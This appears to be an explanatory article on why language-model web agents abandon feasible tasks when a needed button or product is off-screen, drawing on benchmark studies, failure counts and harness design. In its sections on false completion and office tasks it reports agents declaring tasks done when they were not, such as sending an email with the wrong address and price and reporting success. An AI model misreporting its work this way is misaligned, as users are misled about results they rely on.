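# Why language-model web agents give up when a button or product is not in view

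## What does it mean for a web agent to give up too early?

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser on a person's behalf. The model reads a web page, chooses an action such as a click, reads the resulting page, and repeats until the run ends. Researchers test these agents on copies of real sites, with tasks like ordering a product, posting in a forum or looking up a travel time. The agents have improved fast. In *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), the best agent completed 16.4% of 910 such tasks, while college students completed 88.7% of a sample. In *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the two best agents scored 62.3% on a different set of 300 tasks.

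Koh and colleagues used "giving up too early" to describe an agent that ends the run because it doesn't see the button or product it is looking for in the part of the page in view, although scrolling down or searching again would have revealed it. Most failures involve an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong click or a misread price, but this one can happen without any wrong click.

### How the loop works

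A run starts with a task in ordinary language, such as "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating", an example from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that VisualWebArena extends. The program then gives the model an observation, which consists of the current page's address, a list of open tabs, and the current page's content. The content can be a screenshot, the page's raw code, or an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the page's elements with their roles (link, button, text box) and labels. An agent "sees" a page only in the sense that the program puts a picture or description of it into the model's input.

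Every element in the list has a number. If the tree contains the line "[1582] Add to Cart", the model presses that button by writing "click [1582]". Koh and colleagues extended the numbering to pictures with a technique called Set-of-Marks. Their software draws a numbered box around every element a user could click or type into, and the model refers to the number instead of guessing coordinates.

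The other actions are hovering, typing, pressing keys, switching tabs, going back, going to an address, and scrolling up or down. The program carries out the chosen action in the browser, takes a new observation, and asks the model for the next action. The VisualWebArena prompt also includes the model's most recent action, but no earlier ones.

A run normally ends when the model issues a stop action, with or without an answer, or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions the researchers allow. The budget was 30 in WebArena and is 50 in WebArena-Pro. Zhou and colleagues also ended a run when the agent repeated one action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row.

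The loop has changed little since 2023. The simpler agents that Kerboua and colleagues tested still receive an accessibility tree and a numbered screenshot, and they act until they call "done", send a message to the user or reach the limit. The stronger ones are coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which have a terminal and control the browser through a set of tools that includes a page search.

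Koh and colleagues describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step t, the website is in state sₜ. The agent receives a partial observation oₜ of that state and takes an action aₜ. The site then moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), where T describes how the site responds, and the agent receives a new partial observation oₜ₊₁.

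For a shop, the state includes every product, every page, the contents of the cart and the customer's past orders. The WebArena shop, which VisualWebArena reuses, has about 90,000 products. An observation covers one page, and often only the viewport, the part of the page currently on screen, because WebArena has an option to trim the content to a size the model can process. Nearly all of the shop is out of view at every step, and the agent can see more of it only by acting.

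This makes it easy to confuse the absence of an Add to Cart button from the current view (oₜ) with its absence from the whole site (sₜ). An agent that gives up too early knows only that the button isn't in view, but behaves as though the site doesn't have one. A single view can hardly ever support that conclusion.

### Two runs in a shop

Koh and colleagues give two examples, both from the shopping site. Task 248 begins "Order a 6 pack of the green chocolate bars". The agent should then leave a three-star review that mentions shipping if it comes to more than 7% of the total price, and a five-star review otherwise. It has to find the product, add it to the cart, place the order, calculate shipping as a share of the total and write the right review.

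The agent was GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, working from numbered screenshots. It planned the steps correctly and identified the right product, but the "Add to Cart" button was slightly below the visible part of the page. The agent was allowed to scroll, and scrolling down once would have brought the button into view. Instead, it stopped on the first step of its plan.

In task 175, an agent searched the shop, did not see the product it was looking for, and gave up immediately. It had more options than the agent in task 248. It could have tried other search terms, scrolled through the results or browsed by category.

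The same kind of agent did not always give up early. In task 139, set on a forum, GPT-4V had to find a particular image and block the user who had posted it. When its first search for the right forum failed, it tried another route. It opened the full list of forums, found the one for memes, picked out the image and blocked the user.

Koh and colleagues call the problem frequent and report it in all of their agents, but they give no count and describe the two shopping runs in only a few sentences. They infer from the agent's behaviour that it stopped because it did not see the button. This is plausible, since the agent had already done the harder part. Some of the students who tried the benchmark also gave up too early. They searched five to ten minutes for a forum post, failed to find it, and quit because they assumed the task was impossible.

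The agent's instructions gave it little reason to quit. In the system message, the standing text that tells the model what it is doing and how, the description of the stop action reads, "Issue this action when you believe the task is complete." The last rule reads, "Issue stop action when you think you have achieved the objective." Neither line covers a task that cannot be done, even though Koh and colleagues had included 46 impossible tasks among the 910 and required agents to explain why those could not be completed.

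The WebArena prompt instructs the agent to answer "N/A" if it believes "the task is impossible to complete". In 2023, Zhou and colleagues observed agents abandoning feasible tasks and attributed this mostly to that instruction. Assuming the chocolate-bar run used the system message that Koh and colleagues published, its agent gave up without that instruction, so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

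The VisualWebArena prompt includes three worked examples of good behaviour, and none of them involves scrolling. This is a smaller detail, but it may matter too. In the first example the model reads the price of a fax machine off the page and stops at once, in the second it opens the comments on a post, and in the third it types a search for a guitar. Koh and colleagues found that including more examples helped, but they did not test what the examples should contain.

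### The ways a run can end badly

The action list has only one command for ending a task, "stop". An agent issues it whether it has finished, wrongly thinks it has finished, or has given up, so these cases look the same in a log that records only the command. Distinguishing them requires comparing the agent's final report with the actual state of the site.

A web agent gives up too early when it ends a feasible task as impossible or failed while untried actions could still complete it. Stopping is correct if the task is impossible, and a run cut off by the researchers' limit does not count as giving up. Because the agent does not know whether the task can be done, someone else has to establish that it can. Benchmark annotators can check this. For WebArena-Pro, a second annotator confirmed on the live application that each task was feasible.

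| Ending | What ends the run | How things stand at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Premature abandonment | The agent stops and reports that the task is impossible or has failed | The task is feasible and untried actions could complete it |
| False completion | The agent stops and reports that the task is done | The task is not done |
| Premature answer | The agent stops and gives a final answer | The agent has not gathered the evidence the answer needs |
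| Loop | Usually the step budget, or a rule against repetition | The agent has been repeating actions without progress |
| Budget cut-off | The step budget | The task is unfinished, though the agent was still getting somewhere |

The strongest models of late 2026 still sometimes give up too early. Kerboua and colleagues asked agents to publish a page titled "my summer vacation" in a copy of the note-taking service Notion. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrongly concluded that the page did not exist and stopped. The other four coding agents in the comparison published it. In another run, a simpler agent declared a task about a comment infeasible without opening the discussion the task referred to.

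False completion leaves a user worse informed than openly giving up does, because the agent reports success. One agent in the WebArena-Pro tests was supposed to email a colleague, at a given address, to say that a music subscription cost C$11.99 a month. It entered a different address and a price of $9.99, pressed send and reported that it had finished.

An agent that answers too early has usually taken its answer from the first thing on the page that looked relevant. Zhou and colleagues asked a GPT-4 agent for the best-selling product of 2022 in a shop's administration site. The agent took its answer from the home page, which lists best-sellers based on recent purchases. The yearly figure requires a separate report. Such an answer can be right by luck, so it is hard to catch from scores alone.

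An agent stuck in a loop seems to do the opposite of giving up, because it keeps acting without making progress. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that typed "DMV area" repeatedly, until the step limit, into a search box that already contained those words. Later work has sorted loops by type. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed failed runs of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 by hand and defined scroll oscillation as scrolling up and down repeatedly without finding new evidence or changing strategy. *BrowserForge* (2026) has a category for click loops, in which the agent clicks the same spot four or more times while the page stays unchanged. The agent in the chocolate-bar task, by contrast, needed to scroll only once and never did.

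A step limit can end a run that is going well. OpenCode, a coding agent running the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro, had collected order and contact details from two applications and filled in a sales order in a third when it was cut off at its 50th step. The final screenshot in Kerboua and colleagues' records shows the order marked "Not Saved". Because such cases occur, *BrowserForge* separates runs that were making plausible progress when they hit its 30-step limit from runs stuck in click loops.

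Some runs have features of both abandonment and false completion. Gan and colleagues describe a task that called for a February sales report. The agent found the right form and entered the dates, but stopped before running the report. The run is closer to a false completion, because the agent recorded substantial progress in its running notes, not defeat. It also resembles abandonment, because the agent left a feasible task unfinished without trying an obvious action.

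### Why published labels need care

The research literature has no settled vocabulary for these failures, and papers use similar terms for different events. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) uses "early stop" for a run that reached its step limit or broke a rule against repeated or invalid actions, so the agent did not give up. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) uses "premature termination" for agents that settle for a partial answer, which is a premature answer in the table's terms. Kerboua and colleagues use the same phrase for the agent that never opened the discussion, which is abandonment. Gan and colleagues use "exploration unfinished" only for runs that exhausted their budget before reaching the right page, which is not giving up either.

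The number of steps an agent takes does not show whether it gave up too early. The GPT-4V agent in VisualWebArena ended most of its tasks in fewer than ten steps, but its error rate was about the same in short runs as in long ones. Kerboua and colleagues warn against inferring premature termination from run length. A short run may be a quick success, a request for clarification or an outright refusal. To identify abandonment, a reviewer has to read what the agent reported when it stopped and check whether the site still offered a way to complete the task.

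## How often do web agents give up too early?

Recent studies do not clearly show how often web agents give up too early. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured this directly and found that their GPT-4 agent called 54.9% of feasible tasks impossible when its prompt told it how to report impossible tasks. Later researchers have mostly sorted failed runs by cause. Depending on the study, between 13% and 50% of failures fall into the category closest to giving up, but those categories also include runs in which the agent answered hastily or wrongly reported success.

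### What went wrong in 102 failed runs

Gan and colleagues provide the most detailed recent count of how often web agents give up too early. They ran GPT 5.5 with a memory system on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks from WebArena. The system compared the result of each action with what the agent had intended, then updated notes on verified facts, obstacles and next steps. For 143 of the tasks, the agent also had a written guide to the procedure, which listed useful pages and required fields but not the answer.

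With both kinds of help and a limit of 25 steps, the agent completed 63 tasks (38.2%). The benchmark's automatic scorer had counted only 51 of these as successes. Human reviewers added the other 12, typically because the scorer had rejected a correct answer over its format or failed to detect a change the agent had made on the site.

The reviewers then examined each of the 102 real failures to find the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing in its remaining steps. They labeled each run with a single main cause.

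| Main cause of failure | Share | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | 31.4% | 32 |
| Exploration unfinished when the budget ran out | 12.7% | 13 |
| Premature answer | 12.7% | 13 |
| Action written in an invalid format | 8.8% | 9 |
| Form or edit left incomplete | 7.8% | 8 |
| Same action repeated exactly | 6.9% | 7 |
| Wrong item, person, date or number chosen | 5.9% | 6 |
| Other causes | 13.7% | 14 |

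The other causes include repeated searches, in three runs, and loops between pages, in two. Counting these, 44 of the 102 runs failed mainly because the agent repeated itself, and in another 13 it ran out of steps before reaching the right page. GPT 5.5 failed far more often by carrying on without progress than by stopping too soon.

The 13 premature answers are the clearest early stops, but they are not necessarily cases of giving up. Gan and colleagues defined 16 types of failure, and none of them is for an agent that wrongly declares a task impossible. A run that ended with "this shop doesn't sell it" would probably count as a premature answer, but so would a run in which the agent confidently gave the wrong price. The number of runs in which the agent gave up could also be higher than 13. If an agent scrolled up and down for a while and then gave up, the run might well be classified as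 scroll oscillation because that error came first.

The reviewers also checked for the opposite mistake, "completion before stopping", in which the agent reaches the required state but keeps going, spoils its own work or fails to issue a valid stop. This was the main cause of failure in at most one of the 102 runs. Reviewers could trace progress in 40 of the failures that used all 25 steps, and the agent never met every requirement in any of them. At its best point in each run, it had met 56.2% of the requirements on average.

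A run can also fail after the agent has done the hard part. Asked for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, the agent had an answer of about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step, but then wrote its final action in an invalid format. The agent's notes are not a reliable way to identify such failures, since in seven failed runs it recorded the task as 100% complete.

### Fifteen steps or twenty-five

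Gan and colleagues also ran the same tasks with a budget of 15 steps instead of 25, and the number completed barely changed. With the memory system alone, the agent completed 58 tasks with 15 steps and 57 with 25. With the written guides as well, it completed 61 with 15 steps and 63 with 25.

This is weak evidence about step budgets in general. Gan and colleagues caution that the two budgets are not directly comparable, and they ran each task only once per setting. Results for individual tasks varied a lot. At 25 steps, adding the guides turned 20 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures, a net gain of six tasks that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

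Still, extra steps may have done so little because later steps were less productive than early ones. The agent's estimate of its own progress rose by an average of 23.6 percentage points on the first action and 19.0 on the second, but by only 4.2 on the sixth. The agent spent more of its later steps checking, recovering from mistakes and re-exploring the same places. Extra steps give an agent more chances to recover, but also to loop or to leave a page where it had already done the right thing.

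Knowing where to go seems to have mattered more than the action limit. On the 20 tasks that the agent completed only with a guide, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, and the number of runs that hit the limit fell from seven to one. Raising the limit also cannot help an agent that stops on its own at step three.

### Counts from other kinds of task

Early stopping looks much more common in Huang, Huang and colleagues' *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require evidence from at least two web pages. One task asks for the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair has the higher customer rating. In a random sample of 100 failures, the researchers found early stopping in 40%, meaning that the agent gave a final answer after finding only part of the evidence. This figure does not include agents that declared the task impossible.

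Huang and colleagues' paper is recent, but it tested two agent programs, Browser Use and AgentOccam, with an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. The tasks also make this kind of mistake more likely, because the first page an agent finds always looks useful but is never enough. People who checked 100 of the automatically generated answers in the answer key confirmed 87, so a few of the agents' "failures" may have been correct.

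A run could have several labels. The agent failed to reach all the necessary pages in 90% of the sample and relied too heavily on search boxes in 40%. Because these add up to 130%, at least 30% of the sample must have involved both an early stop and a missing page. The percentages don't show whether the agent stopped because it thought it had enough or because it couldn't find the rest.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has a better way to show that a stop was premature. The researchers compared a successful and a failed run of the same task to find the last state of the site that both had visited. If the failing agent committed to an outcome at that point and the successful one did something else, they called this a "premature commit". This comes close to showing that an untried action would have worked, because another agent tried it from the same state and succeeded. The skipped actions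 were mostly inspecting the current page and navigating to another one. For smaller models, the skipped action was a search in 10–16% of cases.

Phone agents offer a rough comparison. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, with a limit of 50 steps. Of 422 failed runs, 51% used all 50 steps, and the researchers classed 26% as "gave up" and 23% as "premature stop". On tasks involving a single app, only 14% of failed runs reached the limit, and the agent ended the rest itself. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, "gave up" in 47% of its failures.

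Jang and colleagues assigned these labels based on how many steps the agent took and how much of the task it had done. They counted a run that ended before the step limit as giving up if the agent had met less than 67% of the task's requirements, and as a premature stop otherwise. They didn't use what the agent reported at the end, so an agent that did a third of the task and announced success is in the same category as one that said it couldn't continue.

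That kind of false report may be common. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, 58.3% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete, and the other 41.7% ran out of budget. No failed run was recorded as an agent openly giving up, either because no agent did so or because the researchers' scheme had no category for it.

Kerboua and colleagues reviewed failures by eight models on WebArena-Pro and saw premature or empty final messages from both of Google's small Gemma models. In the failures they examined from the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model left things out or acted on the wrong item. This fits the idea that stronger models stop early less often, but the evidence is selected examples, not a count.

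### Older counts

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, read a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models and gave each run a single label. One label, "premature task abandonment", is close to giving up too early. They gave it to 8 of 31 failures by GPT-4 1106, a version from late 2023, and to 16 of 32 by the later model o1. Failures from repeating an action that didn't work fell from 12 with GPT-4 1106 to 2 with o1.

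METR's label applies when an agent abandons a task midway and submits either a nonsensical answer or a solution it hasn't checked, often before looking at all the relevant code or information. This is closer to answering prematurely than to declaring the task impossible, so the label doesn't show that models learned to stop looping and started giving up. METR also points out that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its remaining failures came from harder ones. These were also software tasks, with no web pages to scroll.

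Human contractors in the same project also gave up early because of how METR paid them. METR hired them to attempt the tasks so that it could measure how long the tasks take, and it rewarded successful attempts. This encouraged contractors to guess quickly or quit a difficult task for one where they expected to earn more.

Evidence on web agents from 2024 is thinner. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on live websites and gave credit for "key nodes", the steps that any successful route must include. The best agent, which used GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes but finished only 23.1% of the tasks. Many runs therefore ended partway through, though the scores don't show whether the agent stopped or ran out of steps. Pan and colleagues also found that even advanced models misjudged their own intermediate progress, which made the agents perform worse.

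Koh and colleagues' finding that most VisualWebArena runs ended in fewer than ten steps has the same limitation.

### Near-perfect scores on office work

By December 2026, the best agents had almost stopped failing on some browser tasks. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked entirely from screenshots. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the firm reported scores of 98% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

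The remaining losses had little to do with missing buttons. Most of the points the leading models lost came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Across seven models the firm examined closely, misread values and other reading errors accounted for 48–100% of lost points. For four of these models, 29–54% of lost points came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

Agents also rarely noticed that anything was wrong. In 349 of 400 attempts that lost points and that the agent ended itself, it reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. The main risk to a user in this setting is a spreadsheet that looks finished but contains a wrong number.

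The contrast with 38.2% on WebArena-Lite is large, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. GPT 5.5, the model tested on WebArena-Lite, is older than the top models on the office test. It was allowed 25 steps, while Artificial Analysis allowed 120 turns on most tasks and let the agent combine several actions in one turn. The office agents also had a tool for searching the page.

The two tests also score partial success differently. An agent that gets nine out of ten items right earns most of the points in the office test but none on WebArena-Lite. In the failed WebArena-Lite runs that ran out of steps, the agent had often met more than half of the requirements.

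How often an agent gives up probably depends most on the task. An office task comes with a brief and the files to edit. The agent has to read and change them accurately, but it seldom has to decide whether something it can't see exists. On WebArena-Lite, the agent has to find products, forum threads, project settings and places on a map, and a failed search can always mean either that the item isn't there or that the agent hasn't looked properly.

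Better models do not remove this difference. Kerboua and colleagues tested agents on WebArena-Pro, including Claude Opus 5.5, and the best agents reached 62.3%. Live websites also appear to be difficult. In *ClawBench* (2026), which has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did substantially worse than on earlier benchmarks.

News reports about real-world browsing offer less evidence on this question than they seem to. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* describes a study in which the company Decodo gave 45 agents up to two points for each of ten capabilities. No agent got the full 20 points, and the average for completing transactions was 0.43. Agents often reached the checkout but did not complete the purchase.

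Decodo did not count how runs ended, so this result does not show that agents gave up at the last step. Lagonsin (2026) explains in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that the company first scored how clearly each vendor documented a function, then tested selected claims. An agent may also have a good reason to stop at the checkout, since ten of the 45 tools had a documented step requiring the user to confirm an irreversible action such as a purchase.

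### Why the counts cannot be combined

Averaging 12.7%, 26%, 40% and 50% would be meaningless, partly because these are shares of failures, not of tasks. Giving up can account for a larger share of failures even when it happens on fewer tasks. Suppose one agent fails 50 of 100 feasible tasks and wrongly calls ten of them impossible, so giving up accounts for 20% of its failures. If a better agent fails only ten of those tasks and wrongly calls five impossible, giving up accounts for 50% of its failures, although it happens half as often. Something like this may explain part of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 in METR's sample.

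The number of labels per run also changes the result. Gan and colleagues chose one main cause for each failure, so their shares add up to 100%. Huang and colleagues gave some runs more than one label, so their three categories add up to 170%. If they had used only one label per run and always given priority to a missing page, their share for early stopping would have fallen from 40% to 10% or less.

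Finally, studies count different events as early stops. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* reports 24 early stops for one agent and 28 for another. These include runs that hit the step limit, which Jang and colleagues would have put under "budget exhausted". In Huang and colleagues' study, early stops are premature answers.

A more useful measure is the false-impossible rate, the share of feasible tasks that an agent declares impossible:

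false-impossible rate = feasible tasks declared impossible ÷ all feasible tasks attempted

The rate does not rise merely because other kinds of failure become rarer, since its denominator includes the tasks an agent completed. The rate also leaves out loops, budget cut-offs, wrong answers and false reports of success. In the example above, it correctly falls from 10% to 5%.

Existing data can sometimes give an upper bound on how often agents give up too early. Jang and colleagues' annotators had carried out all 133 phone tasks themselves, so every task was feasible. Five models attempted each task, and in about 207 of the 665 runs the agent stopped before the limit and failed. If the agent declared the task impossible in all of those runs, the rate would be about 31%. The true rate is lower if any of those agents wrongly reported success.

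To measure the rate properly, researchers would need to confirm that each task is feasible, save the agent's final message, and decide in advance whether "I couldn't find it" counts as a declaration of impossibility. They would also need some impossible tasks, because an agent that never declares a task impossible would have a false-impossible rate of zero but would miss every case where a shop doesn't stock the product.

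An agent can declare a task impossible because of a login page, an error message or a misunderstanding of the request, so even a precise rate of giving up early would not show how often the cause was a button or product out of view. To separate these cases, a reviewer would have to find the element the agent needed and check whether it was on the page but outside the viewport when the agent stopped.

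## Why does an agent treat an off-screen element as absent?

At each step, a web agent usually receives only part of a page, often with no sign of how much is missing. To tell a button just below the screen from one that doesn't exist, the agent has to expect more content and look for it. Models are much worse at this than at choosing among visible elements. In tests on phone apps in 2026, they chose the right click about 90% of the time when the target was visible, but the right swipe only 43% of the time when they had to swipe to reach the target.

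### How elements drop out of the input

A screenshot shows only what is in the viewport. A text list of the page's elements could include the rest of the page, but some programs limit it to the viewport too. For example, the harness (the code between the model and the browser) in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) starts from the accessibility tree and removes every element that is off-screen, covered by something else or hidden by the page's styling. It then adds four lines giving the task, the last action, any error and the page's address, but not the length of the page or the number of elements removed.

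A limit on input length can hide part of a page even when the agent reads the page's code. In *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained models that take in about 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. They cut longer pages into pieces and, when comparing models, tested each model only on the last piece. In 25% of the test cases, that piece did not contain the element the model had to choose.

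An element can also be missing from a screenshot because the program took it before the page finished loading. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent built for a competition on live websites, where this was a practical problem. Han replaced a fixed three-second wait with one that lasts between one and eight seconds and ends as soon as the page settles. The agent could also reload a page up to twice per task, which rescued two tasks stuck on loading pages.

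The items in a closed menu don't appear in a screenshot, although they may already be in the page's code. Shen and colleagues used page code partly because the accessibility tree can leave out drop-down items. Opening the menu doesn't always help an agent that works from screenshots, because the browser draws some standard drop-down lists outside the page, where the screenshot doesn't capture them. In one of Han's runs, the model clicked such a list nine times and gave up. Han then added a command that sets an option directly. If the option doesn't exist, the command returns the options that do, which gives the agent evidence that the option is absent.

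Many pages also contain panels that scroll separately, such as a list of filters or a row of products. Scrolling the page does not reveal the rest of a panel. The scroll command in *Avenir-Web* (2026) moves the whole page unless the model adds coordinates, which make it move the panel at that point instead. The model therefore has to notice a panel before it can scroll it.

Later pages of search results are harder to deal with because the browser hasn't loaded them. A taller screenshot or the full page code won't include a product on page two, or one that only a different search term would find. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with different search rules. The encyclopedia matches queries strictly by text, so a slightly wrong query can miss an article that exists. On the news site, a vague query can return so many articles that the right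 one is hard to find. *TIMEWARP* also recreates page designs from different eras of the web, and some of the oldest have the search box at the bottom of the page.

### What agents know about the rest of the page

Some designers warn the model that it is seeing only part of a page. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UGround, a model that finds a described element in a screenshot. A second model decides what to do, and its prompt includes a warning that the necessary element may be further down the page and an instruction to scroll down if nothing on the screen is worth using. Its only options are clicking, typing, selecting and scrolling down, so it has no way to give up.

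The prompt in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) describes the screenshot as "a section of a webpage" that may contain nothing useful. The prompt in *WebSight* (2025), by contrast, includes the rule "Don't scroll unless absolutely necessary", though it also instructs the model to try alternatives when its first approach fails. A model could reasonably interpret the scrolling rule to mean that the answer is normally on the first screen.

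Other agents get no description of the page below the visible area. Han's agent, whose code is public, receives the task, the available actions and rules, a text history of its own reasoning and actions, and the five latest screenshots. Sometimes it also receives a one-sentence note about its last action. It has to infer from the screenshots whether the page continues, for example from a product card cut off at the bottom edge.

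The harness can also stop an agent from looking further. The starter code that the competition organisers gave every team ended a task after ten scrolls in a row. This limit is a sensible way to prevent scroll oscillation, but it ended one run in which the agent was reading a long table. Han changed the rule to end a task only if the page had also stopped changing, and two of the three tasks in a small test recovered.

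### How much one empty screen should count

How much an agent should infer from not seeing an element depends on where such elements usually are. Gou and colleagues tested agents on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks from more than 100 websites. Some of its full-page screenshots are 10,000 pixels tall, so the researchers cut each page into blocks of 1,280 by 1,000 pixels and showed the model one block at a time. About 80% of the target elements were in the first block.

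Let p be the probability, before looking, that the page contains the target, and let c be the share of targets that fall in the part already searched. If the agent has not found the target there, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is elsewhere on the page:

P(on the page, given no match so far) = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the page has the button, and a button that is on the page has a 20% chance of being outside the first block. The probability that the button exists but is outside the first block is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the probability that it doesn't exist is 0.05. If the agent doesn't find the button in the first block, the probability that it is further down is 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.05), or about 79%. If the agent had started out only 50% sure, that probability would be 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50), or about 17%.

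| Probability before looking | After a miss in the first block (c = 80%) | After searching further (c = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 95% | 79% | 66% |
| 90% | 64% | 47% |
| 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 2% |

The 90% in the last column is illustrative, not measured. At c = 80%, the break-even starting probability is about 83%. Above that, even after one empty screen, the target is more likely than not to be on the page.

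The two shopping runs that Koh and colleagues described fall at different ends of this table. The agent ordering chocolate bars should have started near the top, because a shop's product page almost always has a way to buy the product. One screen without a button was poor evidence that the button didn't exist. The agent that searched for a product and didn't see it had less reason to expect it further down the results, since a single query can easily miss a product. It still had good reason to try another query, because the calculation applies only to one page, not the whole shop.

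The calculation assumes that the agent never overlooks a target in view. If it overlooks one in ten, the 79% rises to 84%, because not seeing the target is then weaker evidence that it's absent. The calculation also assumes that the page has finished loading, that the target isn't in a closed menu or a separate panel, and that the 80% figure applies to this kind of page. That figure comes from recordings of people completing tasks, so every target in it existed. Large photographs on a product page may push the button below the first screen more often, and a smaller viewport would too. The starting probability also has to be realistic, and an agent that doesn't notice it has opened the wrong page will set it too high.

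The same 80% may help explain why agents rely heavily on what they can see. Assuming that the target is in view is usually correct at any single step, but usually fails at least once over a whole task. If each step independently had an 80% chance of needing only the first block, an agent could finish a five-step task without scrolling only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a ten-step task 11% of the time.

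### What models do when the target is out of view

*Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 218 interactions collected from 55 Android apps. Each model was given a screenshot and a description of an element, and had to choose the next action. In 26 cases, the element was visible and the right action was a click. In the other 192, the model had to swipe to reveal the element or bring it fully into view. The models averaged 90.1% on the clicks and 42.9% on the swipes.

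In 83.7% of the failed swipe cases, the model clicked a visible but wrong element. Hu and colleagues call this pattern "greedy interaction", meaning that the model picks whichever visible element seems most likely to advance the task. This works well when the right element is visible, but when it is off-screen, a wrong element can still seem plausible enough for the model to click.

A wrong click is a different failure from giving up, and the test covered only the next action, so it can't show how often a model would have ended the run. It also used phone screens, which hide more than desktop screens do. The results do show that the problem begins before any decision to stop, because the model doesn't recognise that it needs to explore. A wrong click may also take an agent to a page where the target really is absent.

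The models did better with vertical swipes (57.4%) than horizontal ones (25.3%). They did only about three points worse when swiping inside a small area than across most of the screen. Surprisingly, they did worse when part of the target was showing (36.8%) than when almost none of it was (47.2%). They may have tried to click the visible part instead of bringing the whole element into view.

Position affects agents even when they can scroll freely. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from sites including Amazon and Booking and moved the first item in a list to the end. UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, chose the item in 25.6% of trials when it came first and 11.1% when it came last. Its written reasoning mentioned the item in 55.6% of trials when it came first and 28.6% when it came last. The agents were free to choose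 any item, so skipping the last one was not a mistake. The result suggests that agents give less consideration to items further down, but not that they think the list has ended.

When a model completes more tasks from page code than from screenshots, the viewport can account for only part of the gap, because a model working from screenshots also has to read small text and find the exact place to click. In Ishmam and Marino's benchmark, Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 24.3% of tasks from page code and 0.6% from plain screenshots. The scores for Gemma-3 12B were much closer, at 15.3% and 8.8%.

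### Could training data be responsible?

A model may also fail to look further because its training examples never required it. Shen and colleagues trained a model on recordings from Scribe, a tool that turns a person's actions in a browser into a step-by-step guide. The recordings cover more than 250 web domains and about 6 billion tokens. They include clicks, typing and key combinations, but no scrolling, because the software saved the code of the whole page at each step.

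People presumably scrolled while making these recordings, but the data include only what they did after finding the right element. When a page was too long for the model, Shen and colleagues trained it on the part containing the target element. The model therefore had many examples of choosing an available element but none where the right response was to look elsewhere.

This kind of training makes sense for an agent that also reads whole pages when in use, but it is risky for one that sees one screen at a time. Shen and colleagues' results don't show that such training makes agents give up, so this explanation is plausible but needs a direct test.

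UGround's training has a similar bias. Each of its roughly 10 million examples pairs a screenshot and a description with the position of the element described, so the element is always on the screen. When Gou and colleagues reviewed their agents' failures, one common error was that the model choosing the action described an element that wasn't on the screen. A model trained only to return a position has no obvious way to indicate that the element is missing.

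The phone-app results fit the same explanation. Three models built to operate screens got every click right but only 35–42% of the swipes. Their training evidently left them worse at exploring than at clicking.

Missing examples can't explain everything, though. *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents scrolled aimlessly and repeatedly when an essential link wasn't near the top of the page. Those agents knew how to scroll, but they seem to have lacked a sense of what they were looking for and which parts of the page they had already searched.

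### Changing what the agent sees or can do

One remedy is to have the program, rather than the model, decide when to scroll. In Gou and colleagues' tests, whenever the model found no valid action in the current block of the page, the program moved to the next block instead of ending the run.

Shen and colleagues' program scrolls later, after the model has chosen an element. If the element is outside the viewport, the program scrolls until it is inside. In one WebArena run, the agent searched for a particular packet of orchid roots, scrolled down to the product, opened its page and added it to a wish list. This method can bring a known element into view, but it can't find one that was missing from the model's input. To reduce that risk, the program runs the model on every piece of a long page and then chooses among the suggested actions. Both teams report scores for their complete systems,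 so the scores don't show how much the scrolling contributed.

Yang and colleagues went further and removed the scroll action. Their agent, AgentOccam, receives the text of the full page, so it doesn't need to scroll. Its success rate on WebArena was 26.6 percentage points higher than that of a similar plain agent. They had also removed other actions, shortened the page text and added planning commands, so the gain is not due to full-page text alone.

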